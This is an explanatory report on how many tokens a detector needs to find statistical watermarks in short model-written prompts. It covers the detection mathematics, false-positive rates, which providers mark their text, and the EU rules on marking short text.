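# Detecting statistical token watermarks in short model-written prompts: how many tokens are needed

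## How a token watermark is written into text and tested for

A token watermark is a statistical pattern in the tokens that a language model picks, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The model's provider creates the pattern with a secret number, called the key. Anyone who has the key can test a text for the pattern, while a reader without it sees ordinary prose. The watermark uses no hidden characters or metadata, so it survives copying and pasting. Evidence of the watermark builds up token by token, so a test can give a firm answer on a long text but a weak answer or none on a short one.

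Length becomes a problem when the text being tested is a prompt, the instruction or question a person gives to an AI system. Some prompts are written by a language model and copied by a user from one system into another. Such a prompt may have ten tokens if it is a bare command, or a few hundred if it sets out a task in detail. Published estimates differ widely on how many tokens a test needs to flag a prompt as model-written without also flagging prompts that people wrote themselves. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that "a few hundred tokens" seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal, whereas Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) spoke of as few as 25 in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Both figures can be right, because the number depends on the scheme, the error rate the tester accepts and, above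 all, how freely the text could have been worded.

Aaronson devised his scheme at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published theirs, which works on a different principle, in 2023. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes a third scheme, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text.

### How a model picks a token

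A language model writes from left to right. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which holds 32,000 tokens in the LLaMA models and 50,257 in GPT-2, according to Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits l into probabilities p that add up to one:

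pₖ = exp(lₖ/τ) / Σᵢ exp(lᵢ/τ)

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

The symbol τ stands for the temperature, a setting that controls how even the token probabilities are. If two tokens have probabilities of 75% and 25% at a temperature of 1, the split becomes 90% to 10% at 0.5 and roughly 63% to 37% at 2. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so no randomness remains. Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before the draw, keeping either a fixed number of the most likely candidates (top-k sampling) or just enough of them to cover a chosen share of the probability (top-p sampling). A watermark depends on the randomness left after these adjustments.

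### Settling the choice with a key

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and…". The next word could well be "overcast" or "grey", and a model ordinarily uses a random number to pick between them. A watermarked model instead uses a number computed from the key and the previous few words.

The computation uses a hash function, which turns its input into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. In their experiments, Dathathri and colleagues hash the key together with the last four tokens. These four tokens are the watermark's context window, which is separate from the model's own, much longer context window. The hash seeds a set of pseudorandom values, and a sampling rule combines them with the model's probabilities to choose the next token. The window then moves along by one token, so the next position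 gets new values.

Li and colleagues describe the simplest case, which they call a baby watermark. The model has only two tokens, 0 and 1, and gives token 0 probability P₀. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number ζ between 0 and 1. The software writes 0 if ζ is at most P₀ and 1 otherwise. Because ζ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, token 0 still appears with probability P₀. A watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average over keys is called distortion-free. The tokens are still correlated with ζ, since low values produce 0 and high values produce 1.

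Practical schemes have to handle tens of thousands of candidate tokens, and they differ in their sampling rule. The green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues raises the probability of a keyed subset of the vocabulary at each step, which distorts the probabilities somewhat. Aaronson's Gumbel scheme replaces the random draw with a keyed one and is distortion-free. SynthID-Text uses tournament sampling, which selects a token through keyed knockout rounds between candidates, and is distortion-free in its standard configuration.

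To test a text, the detector splits it into tokens and hashes the key with the tokens before each position, which recovers the pseudorandom values the generator used. It then measures how well the tokens agree with those values. The detector needs neither the model nor the user's original request, which is missing when someone pastes only a model-written prompt into another system. A reader of Aaronson's *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* asked how this could work, given that the probability of a word depends on everything before it, including the missing request. Aaronson replied that this was the main technical problem his scheme had solved. The key determines which short sequences of tokens are favoured, regardless of the request and the probabilities, so the key holder can look for an excess of those sequences in the text alone.

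With a window of four, the first four tokens of the pasted text lack a complete context, so the detector cannot recover their values. A repeated sequence yields the same value again and adds no new evidence, so a well-designed detector counts it once. The remaining tokens are the scored tokens, and T is their number from here on. With this window, a ten-token command has at most six scored tokens.

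### The hypothesis test

The test starts by assuming that the text is unmarked (the null hypothesis). Li and colleagues define this as text written by a human. Kirchenbauer and colleagues define it as text whose writer, human or model, had no knowledge of the watermark rule. The second definition is more accurate for prompts, because text from another company's model, or from a model with its watermark switched off, behaves in the test exactly like human writing.

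The detector gives each scored token a number that tends to be higher in marked text, then adds these numbers up. For the baby watermark, Li and colleagues use (2w − 1)(2ζ − 1), where w is the token, 0 or 1, and ζ is the pseudorandom value. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when w and ζ agree. The writer of unmarked text did not know ζ, so agreement and disagreement are equally likely and the average is zero, however predictable the text is. The tester can therefore calculate how unmarked text will score without knowing its author or subject.

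That calculation gives the p-value, which is the probability that an unmarked text of the same length would score at least as high as the text being tested. For instance, if the scores of 100 tokens add up to 20 under the baby watermark, the p-value is about 3 in 10,000. The probability that the text is unmarked is a different quantity, because it also depends on how common marked texts are among those the tester examines.

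The tester fixes a threshold in advance and flags every text that scores above it. The false-positive rate, or type I error rate, is the share of unmarked texts that are flagged. Detection power is the share of marked texts that are flagged, and the marked texts that are missed are type II errors. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold four standard deviations above the average for unmarked text, which corresponds to about 3 false positives in 100,000. Dathathri and colleagues measure power at a much looser false-positive rate of 1 in 100. The tester can set the rate exactly for some scores, such as the one in *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a more recent watermark and derives the full distribution of its score for unmarked text of any length.

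A stricter threshold always lowers the power if nothing else changes. The two error rates improve together only when the text supplies more signal.

### Entropy and the running example

The amount of watermark signal depends on entropy, a measure of how open the choice of each token was. The entropy of a single token choice is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the probabilities p of all candidate tokens and measured in nats. (Base-2 logarithms give bits, and one bit equals 0.693 nats.) After "2 + 2 =", nearly all the probability is on "4", so the entropy is close to zero. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a 90/10 choice has 0.325 nats.

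A token with no entropy is called a forced token. Anthropic gives the example of the title that begins "Principia", which only "Mathematica" can complete, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues give "Barack", which is almost always followed by "Obama". A distortion-free watermark cannot leave a trace on such a token. In the baby watermark, a model that is certain of token 1 writes 1 for every value of ζ, so the token matches ζ only by chance, as in unmarked text. The average score per token is 0.5 when the two tokens are equally likely, but 0.18 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%. Scores in full-sized schemes also depend on entropy. *TextSeal* proves a lower bound on the expected score of marked text that rises in proportion to the text's total entropy.

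This report uses two imaginary texts to compare the schemes. In the *even-choice text*, every token is a choice between two equally likely options, which gives 0.693 nats of entropy per token. In the harder *one-in-four text*, only every fourth token offers that choice and the others are forced, so the average is 0.173 nats per token.

Neither text represents real writing, but measurements suggest that the even-choice text gives the more optimistic picture of detection. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) examined next-token probabilities in popular open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found that a single token held more than half of the probability in about 90% of cases. It also found that, among distributions with the same top probability of at least one half, detection is hardest when there are only two possible tokens, which is a reason to calculate with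 two options rather than many. Li and colleagues recorded 4,997 top probabilities from ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, and the leading token had a probability above 99% in about three cases in ten, well below the three in four assumed in the one-in-four text. But many of the remaining choices were surely less even than a coin toss, and Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token.

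### Why a weaker signal needs so much more text

Suppose that each scored token in a marked text raises the expected score by an amount μ above that of unmarked text. After T tokens the expected score is Tμ higher. The random variation grows more slowly, because lucky and unlucky tokens partly cancel. It is the variances that add up: if one token has variance σ², then T tokens have variance Tσ², and the standard deviation of the sum is σ√T. The signal therefore stands out from the noise by a factor of

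Tμ / (σ√T) = √T × μ/σ

To keep this ratio constant when μ halves, √T has to double, and T has to quadruple. This is the square-root rule.

Under the baby watermark, the scores of unmarked tokens have a mean of zero and a variance of one third, so a 1% false-positive rate requires a threshold of about 1.34 × √T on the total score of T tokens. Marked tokens have an expected score of 0.5 in the even-choice text and 0.125 in the one-in-four text. A normal approximation gives the following figures.

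| Scored tokens | Threshold at 1% false positives | Even-choice text: expected score | Even-choice text: power | One-in-four text: expected score | One-in-four text: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.7 | 12.5 | over 99% | 3.1 | 8% |
| 100 | 13.4 | 50 | over 99% | 12.5 | 43% |
| 400 | 26.9 | 200 | over 99% | 50 | 99% |

The expected score reaches the threshold after about 7 tokens of the even-choice text and about 115 tokens of the one-in-four text. At those lengths, the test catches roughly half of the marked texts. The one-in-four text has a quarter of the signal per token, so it needs about sixteen times the length. These token counts apply only to the toy scheme, but the proportions carry over to the three real ones.

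One factor of four arises because only every fourth token in the one-in-four text is an open choice. The other comes from the forced tokens, which add no signal but as much noise as any token in unmarked text. A detector that could identify the forced tokens and skip them would need only about 29 tokens in all. *TextSeal* applies this idea by weighting each token by its entropy, but the detector must then estimate how open each choice was, which the plain test does not require.

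When the average entropy per token, h, is small, earlier watermarks such as Aaronson's and Kirchenbauer's need a number of tokens proportional to 1/h². Better schemes are conceivable. In *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show that the theoretical minimum is proportional to (1/h) × ln(1/h), which grows much more slowly as h shrinks. In a trial with Llama2-7B-chat at a temperature of 0.7 and a false-positive rate below 2%, their own watermark needed 24 tokens on average. However, its detector had access to the model and the original request, and the request is usually unavailable for a pasted prompt. Huang and colleagues also prove that a detector without that access could achieve the same rate in principle, but they prove only that a suitable watermark exists, not how to construct it.

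## Checking whether a short text was marked and who can test it

A token count is useful only if the model that wrote the prompt had its watermark switched on and the tester can use the matching key. In late 2026, whether the watermark was on depends on the provider, the model, the date of the text and, for ChatGPT, the user's location. Access to the key depends mainly on who the tester is. Unmarked text scores like human writing at any length, so a tester who skips these checks may mistake unmarked model output for human writing.

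### Which models mark their text

Google has marked text from its Gemini models with SynthID-Text since 2024 (Hamamoto, *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, 2026). The mark covers most text generated by Google's AI, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. A prompt from Gemini may therefore lack it.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text and that older models would get the watermark over the following months. The company did not give its version's settings, such as exactly how many preceding tokens it hashes, so published results for SynthID-Text apply only roughly to Claude.

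By early December, Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with a text watermark, from the old Claude Opus 3 to the recent Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The watermark applies to text from the Claude apps, the programming tool Claude Code and the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. It also applies to supported models used through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic uses it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region.

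Whether a prompt carries a watermark depends on when it was written as well as which model wrote it. An earlier version of Anthropic's table, from before 10 November, apparently showed no text watermark for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but the December version shows one for all four. A prompt that Opus 4.5 wrote in July 2026 therefore has no watermark to detect, even though the table now lists one for that model.

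Anthropic also warns that text from six of its older models (Opus 3, Haiku 4.5, and versions 4.5 and 4.6 of both Opus and Sonnet) may not be reliably watermarked if someone changes the temperature, top_p or top_k from its default. It does not explain why. Lower values would weaken any watermark by reducing randomness, but a higher temperature should strengthen it, so lost randomness cannot be the whole explanation. The warning mostly concerns prompts that developers generate through the API, where they can change these settings.

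OpenAI took much longer to release a text watermark, although Aaronson had worked on one there in 2022. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted a report on internal documents that helps explain the delay. In an April 2023 survey of ChatGPT users, 69% expected detection technology to lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. OpenAI also warned in 2024 that users could remove the watermark by having another model rewrite the text, and that watermarking might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English is not their first language. As late as September 2026, OpenAI's customer help page *EU AI Act* mentioned watermarks for images and audio but none for text.

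On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced a text watermark named textGrain. According to Hamamoto, it planned to introduce the watermark over the following weeks in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, but only in the EU. Developers anywhere can switch it on for selected models in the API, where it is off by default. A month later Hamamoto could not confirm that it had reached individual users. Under this plan, ChatGPT does not watermark a prompt it writes for someone in Japan or the United States, while a supported Claude model given the same request marks its text in any country.

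Less is public about other providers. According to the European Commission, about 190 organisations had signed the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content by the end of July 2026. Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere are among them. Signing commits a company to marking its output but does not show that a particular model already does so. xAI, which makes the Grok models, was not on the list on 24 September, and Hamamoto found no statement from the company that Grok's text carries a watermark. Watermarking can never be guaranteed for open-weight models, because whoever downloads one also controls the software that draws the tokens and can leave the watermark out.

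### What EU rules require for short text

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The Act lets providers choose the technique. The exemptions that matter for prompts come from two later documents, a code of practice and a set of guidelines. News reports and legal summaries do not always distinguish between the two.

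The 200-token threshold comes from the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. According to the code, companies that choose to sign it get a simpler way to demonstrate that they comply with the EU AI Act. According to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), signatories must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) but need not watermark "very short text" below that length. Free-form text stands alone, like a chatbot's reply, and cannot carry metadata as a PDF can.

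The threshold does not mark the point at which detection starts to work. PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code as advertisers face 3% turnover fines* (2026) notes that the Code's drafters expect the figure to fall as methods improve, and that they concede a watermark may be less reliable in text only somewhat longer than 200 tokens than in longer passages. At 200 tokens, the baby watermark's test still misses about four in five marked texts at a 1% false-positive rate if only every eighth token is an open choice and the rest are forced.

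In the first draft of the Code, the European Commission (2025) listed very short texts and software code as open questions, partly because it was concerned that marking very short texts would reduce their quality. That concern applies to schemes that distort the model's probabilities. With a distortion-free scheme, the main difficulty is that a short text contains too little signal.

The remaining exemptions come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, which interpret Article 50 for all providers, whether or not they signed the Code. The Commission's summary of the guidelines, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, lists exemptions for "a short sequence of numbers, symbols or letters" and for source code. Outputs "intended to be exclusively communicated from machine-to-machine"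 are also exempt, provided that software processes them automatically and no human sees them. The Commission also exempts outputs that stay within closed industrial or product-development environments, unless they are the final product.

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists captions, interface labels and alt-text (written descriptions of images on web pages) among the short outputs covered by these exemptions. It also lists AI-generated translations and standard editing that leaves the meaning unchanged. According to William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, the exemption for source code probably covers comments inside the code but not separate explanations in ordinary language, though the exact boundary is uncertain.

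None of these sources discusses prompts as such, but the rules suggest the following treatment.

| Text written by a model | Does the provider have to mark it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A command for a computer's terminal | Probably not | Guidelines: source code or a short sequence of symbols |
| An instruction of one or two sentences | No watermark needed from signatories | Code: under 200 tokens |
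| A detailed prompt of 300 tokens | Yes | No exemption applies |
| An instruction that one AI agent sends to another, unseen by people | No | Guidelines: machine-to-machine output |
| A translation of a prompt that the user wrote | Probably not | Guidelines: translations |

The exemption for machine-to-machine output rarely covers pasted prompts. A person who copies a prompt from a chatbot has seen it, so the provider cannot claim that no human was exposed to it. The same wording can be exempt when one program passes it to another. The status of a two-sentence instruction is less clear for a provider that has not signed the Code. Such an instruction is longer than a caption or label, and the provider cannot simply rely on the 200-token threshold but must show that its own approach is adequate.

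The threshold also applies to the length of the text the model generates, which may differ from the length of the text someone pastes. Suppose a user asks for a good prompt and receives a 350-token reply with an introduction, a 60-token prompt and some advice on using it. The provider must watermark the reply. If the user copies only the prompt, those 60 tokens still carry the watermark, except for the first few, whose context is missing. A user can also assemble a 300-token prompt from six short replies, none of which the provider had to mark.

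Anthropic's help page states that "Embedded watermarks will apply to all generated text by supported models," which contradicts press reports that Claude leaves text below the 200-token threshold unmarked. The threshold is the minimum that the Code requires of its signatories, and Anthropic goes beyond it. Anthropic also marks translations, which the guidelines exempt. Marking everything is simpler too. A model produces its reply one token at a time, so the software cannot determine at the start whether the reply will end after 20 tokens or 2,000. To leave only short replies unmarked, it would have to start the watermark late, which would leave the opening of every long reply unmarked, or hold the text back until the length was clear.

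A 20-token instruction from a current Claude model therefore carries a watermark, but the text may be too short for anyone to detect it. Anthropic warns that a very short passage may leave "too little text for a reliable signal". Watermarks are even harder to detect in terminal commands, because most of the tokens have to be exact, which leaves few word choices for the watermark to affect.

### Who can run the test

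The Code obliges signatories to offer a way to check whether content came from their systems, in principle free of charge. Regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups get free access with no volume limit. But the drafters made an exception for free-form text because its watermarks are less reliable. According to PPC Land, providers may restrict the detector for such text to verified expert users. An ordinary company that wants to screen prompts that customers paste into its support chatbot has no general right to a detector.

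In early December 2026, Anthropic's text detector was still in private preview. The groups with privileged access under the Code could apply to use it, as could selected businesses that must check the marks on their own Claude output. Anthropic said it planned to widen access over time. Its free public checker reads only signed metadata attached to files, so it cannot check a pasted prompt.

OpenAI also has a public website and an API for verifying provenance signals, but in September these covered images and audio. It is opening the textGrain detector first to approved researchers and expert organisations.

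Google's open-source implementation of SynthID-Text is available in the Transformers software library. Its detector classifies a text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. Developers can use it to mark and test the output of models they run themselves, but not to test for Gemini's watermark, which would require Google's secret key. Users of the Gemini app can also check for Google's watermarks, but the December 2025 version that PPC Land describes is for video.

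A tester who does not know where a prompt came from has to try several detectors, since one provider's key cannot reveal another provider's watermark. Each additional test adds another chance of a false positive. The Code aims to make the search easier by requiring signatories to make their detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. Freshfields lists options including a standard interface that forwards a query to the right detector, a detector shared by several companies, and a publicly readable signpost in the content that names the detector to use. In a ten-token command, a signpost hidden in the wording would have to compete with the watermark for the few open word choices.

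A system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) may contain trade secrets, so confidentiality also matters. Under the Code, a provider may store submitted text only during the test and must delete it immediately afterwards. The submitter can request a signed result with a timestamp and a hash of the text, which is enough to prove later which text was tested.

The providers are in the best position to test prompts on a large scale. Anthropic holds the key to Claude's watermark and receives the prompts that people paste into Claude, so it could test them without asking another company. It could not recognise a prompt written by Gemini or ChatGPT with that key. None of the companies' announcements describes screening incoming prompts for watermarks.

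Even with access to a detector, a tester would have no published figure for how many tokens it needs. Anthropic's announcement and help page give no minimum length, false-positive rate or power curve (the share of marked texts detected at each length). The company says it will publish more technical guidance. Google tells developers, also without figures, that its watermark is less effective on factual answers and that detection confidence drops after heavy rewriting or translation. Dathathri and colleagues published detection rates for SynthID-Text at different lengths, but a commercial detector may not use the same settings as their experiments.

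According to press reports cited by Hamamoto, the detection rate for OpenAI's textGrain was about 92% on unedited text and about 66% after 10% of the words were replaced with synonyms. Hamamoto did not check these figures against OpenAI's own account, and he gives neither the length of the texts nor the false-positive rate. A detector could catch 92% of 1,000-token essays and still miss nearly all 30-token prompts. For now, the required length has to be estimated from research on each scheme and an estimate of the prompt's entropy.

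### Looking up the text in a provider's records

Logging needs no statistical signal. The provider stores the text its models generate, or a compact fingerprint of it, and later checks whether a submitted text matches. A European Commission study (2026) of how to mark and detect AI-generated text covered five approaches: logging, watermarking, structural marking, metadata, and detectors that look for typical features of AI writing. The first draft of the Code required providers to use fingerprinting or logging "where necessary". The final version makes both optional additions to the required marks (Wilson Sonsini, *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice*, 2026).

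A provider that logs its model's outputs can look up a text of any length, even one in which every token was forced and the watermark left no trace. This also works for text from before the provider introduced a watermark, if the provider kept its records. But a match shows only that the model once produced the same words. People type "git status" or "Summarise this in three bullet points" every day, and models write the same strings. A large log will contain nearly every common command, so a match gives almost no evidence of who wrote a particular copy. A watermark can't distinguish the copies either, because identical strings get identical scores.

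In the even-choice text, accidental matches quickly become rarer as the text gets longer. Ten tokens with two equally likely options each allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. If the model has answered the same request 10,000 times, the log will almost certainly contain all of them, and a person who chooses among the same options will match one by accident. At 100 tokens there are about 10³⁰ versions, so an accidental match is practically impossible. The one-in-four text has only 25 open choices in 100 tokens, which allow about 34 million versions. The chance of an accidental match is about 3 in 10,000 with 10,000 stored replies, but about 95% with 100 million. Unlike the false-positive rate of a watermark test, the error rate of a lookup therefore depends on the size of the log and on how predictably people write.

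A provider could reduce accidental matches by searching only the replies that the same user received in the preceding hour. If the user received a command at 10:02 and pasted the identical command at 10:03, they probably copied it, even if the string is very short. However, the provider would have to link stored text to an account, which is much worse for privacy. Claude's watermark contains no information about the user or the conversation.

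Prompts that users edit before pasting are also hard to trace through a log, because changing one character completely changes a conventional hash of the whole text. The provider can instead store hashes of overlapping fragments and look for partial matches, but shorter fragments are more likely to occur in other people's writing. Very short prompts are hard to trace for much the same reason.

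## Choosing a false-positive rate for a stream of prompts

A tester who has the right key must next decide what share of unmarked prompts the test may wrongly flag. Many papers report detection power at a false-positive rate of 1%, as Dathathri and colleagues do for SynthID-Text. That rate suits a benchmark because the few hundred or few thousand unmarked texts it typically contains yield enough false positives to measure, and a wrong flag harms nobody.

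If a filter checks every incoming prompt, a billion unmarked prompts a day produce 10 million false flags at a 1% false-positive rate and 1,000 at one in a million. ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day by mid-2025, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT’s daily prompt count*. In August 2025 OpenAI put the number of daily messages above 3 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users, Up 4x From Last Year*. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then and 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). If each user still sends as many messages as in 2025, the total is now about 5 billion a day, and a 1% rate could mean nearly 50 million false flags.

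At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who types 20 prompts a day can expect about six false flags a month. At a rate of one in a million, the chance of even one false flag in a month is about 0.06%.

These figures are averages, and the actual count varies more when many people type the same prompt. If 100,000 people type the same command every day and it happens to score above the threshold, the detector flags all 100,000 copies each day until the provider changes the key. At a 1% false-positive rate, this happens to roughly one common command in a hundred. A provider could find most of these commands in advance by scoring a list of common prompts, and exempt them.

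### How many of the flags are right

Someone looking at a flagged prompt wants to know the chance that it really is marked. Bayes' rule gives that chance:

P(marked | flagged) = πB / (πB + (1 − π)α)

Suppose that 5% of the tested prompts carry the watermark (π = 0.05), the detection power is 50% (B = 0.5) and the false-positive rate is 1% (α = 0.01). Out of a million prompts, 50,000 are marked, and the test flags 25,000 of them. It also flags 9,500 of the 950,000 unmarked prompts, so about 72% of the 34,500 flags are correct.

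The table repeats the calculation for other values. The 8% power is what the baby watermark achieved on 25 tokens of the one-in-four text.

| Share marked | Power | False-positive rate | Correct flags per million prompts | False flags per million prompts | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 250,000 | 5,000 | 98% |
| 5% | 50% | 1% | 25,000 | 9,500 | 72% |
| 5% | 8% | 1% | 4,000 | 9,500 | 30% |
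| 1% | 50% | 1% | 5,000 | 9,900 | 34% |
| 1% | 8% | 1% | 800 | 9,900 | 7% |
| 1% | 8% | 1 in a million | 800 | 1 | 99.9% |

The first row resembles a benchmark with equal numbers of watermarked and unwatermarked texts, where a 1% false-positive rate looks strict. In a real stream, the watermarked share is uncertain and probably much lower. It is also smaller than the share of model-written prompts, because some models don't watermark their output and each key detects only text watermarked with that key.

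Short prompts make the flags across the whole stream less reliable. With 5% of prompts marked and a 1% false-positive rate, 84% of the flags on 400-token prompts of the one-in-four kind are correct, compared with 30% of the flags on 25-token prompts. Both lengths produce false flags at the same rate, but the short prompts produce few correct ones. A tester who skips the shortest prompts therefore avoids many false flags and loses few detections.

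A 1% false-positive rate can still be useful on a large stream if nobody acts on individual flags. A provider that only wants to estimate the share of marked prompts can correct for the false positives. In the first worked example, the test flags 3.45% of prompts, and (3.45 − 1) / (50 − 1) recovers the true share of 5%. But the correction requires a good estimate of the test's power, which is small and hard to measure for short prompts.

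### What a stricter rate costs

When the scores of unmarked text follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the false-positive rate determines the threshold. The threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average for a rate of 1%, and 4.75 for one in a million. By the square-root rule, the length of text needed to reach a threshold grows with the square of that threshold. The last column below compares the lengths at which the test catches half of the marked texts.

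| False-positive rate | Threshold in standard deviations | False flags per billion unmarked prompts | Text needed compared with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 10 million | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 1 million | 1.8 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 100,000 | 2.6 times |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 1,000 | 4.2 times |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 1 | 6.6 times |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to one in a million makes false flags 10,000 times rarer but requires about four times as much text. This is worthwhile for long documents, but a prompt has a fixed length, so the stricter rate reduces the test's power instead. Under the baby watermark, the test catches 43% of 100-token samples of the one-in-four text at 1%, but only about 0.2% at one in a million. At 400 tokens, the power falls from 99% to about 32%. Reaching the 8% power in the last row of the Bayes table would take about 260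 tokens at one in a million, compared with 25 at 1%.

### Why short texts need exact tails

The sum of many small random scores is close to normal in the middle of its range, but the approximation gets worse in the tails, where a strict threshold lies. The error can be large when there are few tokens.

The Gumbel scheme gives each token the score −ln(1 − r), where r is the token's keyed pseudorandom value between 0 and 1. In unmarked text the average score is 1, but about one token in 150 scores above 5, so a few high-scoring tokens can greatly raise the total for a short text. The total over T tokens exactly follows a gamma distribution with mean T and variance T. For 25 tokens, the normal approximation gives a one-in-a-million threshold of 48.8. Under the gamma distribution, unmarked text exceeds 48.8 about 66 times in a million, and the correct threshold is 56.3. The approximation is much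 closer at a target rate of 1%, where the true rate is 1.8%, so a tester could easily miss the problem in a small benchmark and then encounter it in production.

The green-list scheme counts how many tokens fall in a keyed subset of the vocabulary, the green list. If the list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, each token of unmarked text has a one-in-four chance of being green, and the count follows a binomial distribution. For an unmarked prompt with 16 scored tokens, the expected count is 4 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so a count of 13 is 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. The normal approximation gives this count a p-value of about 1 in 10 million. The binomial p-value is 3.8 in a million, 37 times as high and too high to flag the prompt at a false-positive rate of one in a million.

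The binomial test also limits how small a command's p-value can be. When all six scored tokens of a ten-token command are green, the p-value is 1 in 4,096 (one quarter to the sixth power), so no ten-token command can reach the one-in-a-million level with this green list. Reaching that level takes at least ten scored tokens, even if all of them are green.

### Nominal and measured rates

Until 2023, researchers had checked false-positive rates on only about 500 unmarked texts. In *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023) checked the green-list and Gumbel schemes on 100,000 Wikipedia texts in several languages, each cut to 256 tokens. They tested every text with ten keys, for a total of a million tests for each scheme and window length.

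With the normal approximation, the measured false-positive rates were much higher than the nominal ones. Longer context windows narrowed the gap, but Fernandez and colleagues estimated that reliable p-values would need windows far longer than eight tokens. A long window makes the watermark fragile, because one edited word changes the context of many later tokens.

Replacing the normal curve with the binomial and gamma tails brought the measured false-positive rates closer to the nominal ones, but repeated text still caused a discrepancy. One unmarked text about a genus of insects contained a long run of identical tokens and got a p-value of 10⁻²¹ from the green-list test, because the detector counted the same chance match as new evidence each time it recurred. Prompts with bullet lists or templates are prone to the same error. The researchers fixed it by scoring each combination of context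 and token only once. Measured and nominal rates then matched, except for a watermark without any context window, whose false positives were still slightly more frequent than predicted.

The match is less certain at one in a million than at looser rates, because a million tests should produce only one false positive, and these tests used the same 100,000 texts ten times each. Confidence at such strict rates therefore rests mainly on the mathematics. *TextSeal* also rejects the normal approximation because the scores have heavy tails, and it found its gamma-based p-values well calibrated on unmarked text.

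Checks on far fewer texts remain common. *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) measured the false positives of five schemes, including the green-list scheme and SynthID, on 1,000 human-written texts of 200 tokens each. Its own scheme wrongly flagged 0.2% of them with one model's vocabulary and 0.7% with another's. A sample of that size can separate a 0.2% rate from a 5% rate, but it cannot support a claim of one in a million, since even zero false flags would leave a true rate of 0.3% plausible. To rule out rates above one in a million with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three million independent unmarked texts with no false flags. To test a prompt filter, those texts should also be prompts with the lengths and repetitions of the real stream, not encyclopedia passages.

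Fernandez and colleagues also measured power at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, using replies from the chat model Guanaco-7b with about 150 scored tokens each. With a four-token window, the Gumbel test caught 71% of marked replies at a temperature of 1. The green-list test caught 44% when the scheme added 2 to the logits of green tokens, and 76% when it added 3. The tests therefore missed 24% to 56% of marked replies, even though these replies are much longer than most commands.

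### Testing with many keys

All these rates assume a single test with a single key, but a tester may need several keys. A provider may use different keys for different models. A provider that changes its key regularly has to keep testing with the old ones, because a user can paste a prompt that a model wrote months ago. If the prompt's origin is unknown, the tester has to try other companies' keys too.

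If each test has a false-positive rate p and the keys are independent, the chance that at least one of M keys triggers a false flag is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. At a rate of 1% per key, the chance is 18% with 20 keys, and a false flag is practically certain with 2,000. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable overall rate by the number of keys. To keep the overall rate at 1% with 20 keys, each test must have a false-positive rate of 0.05%.

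The extra text needed to test more keys depends on how strict the test already was. At an overall rate of 1%, going from one key to 20 raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.29 standard deviations and doubles the text needed. At one in a million, the threshold rises from 4.75 to 5.33, which requires only about a quarter more text. Even 2,000 keys require about 65% more at that rate. A tester who has already chosen a strict rate can therefore test many keys on a long text, but a short prompt that barely reaches the threshold with one key will fail with 20.

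The problem grows when a provider gives every user a separate key to trace texts to accounts. Fernandez and colleagues simulated this with texts averaging 149 tokens. Among 100,000 users, they identified the source of a marked text about half the time at an overall false-positive rate of one in a million, which requires a rate of about 1 in 100 billion for each key. At this scale, the strict threshold also kept the test from naming the wrong user for any marked text it flagged.

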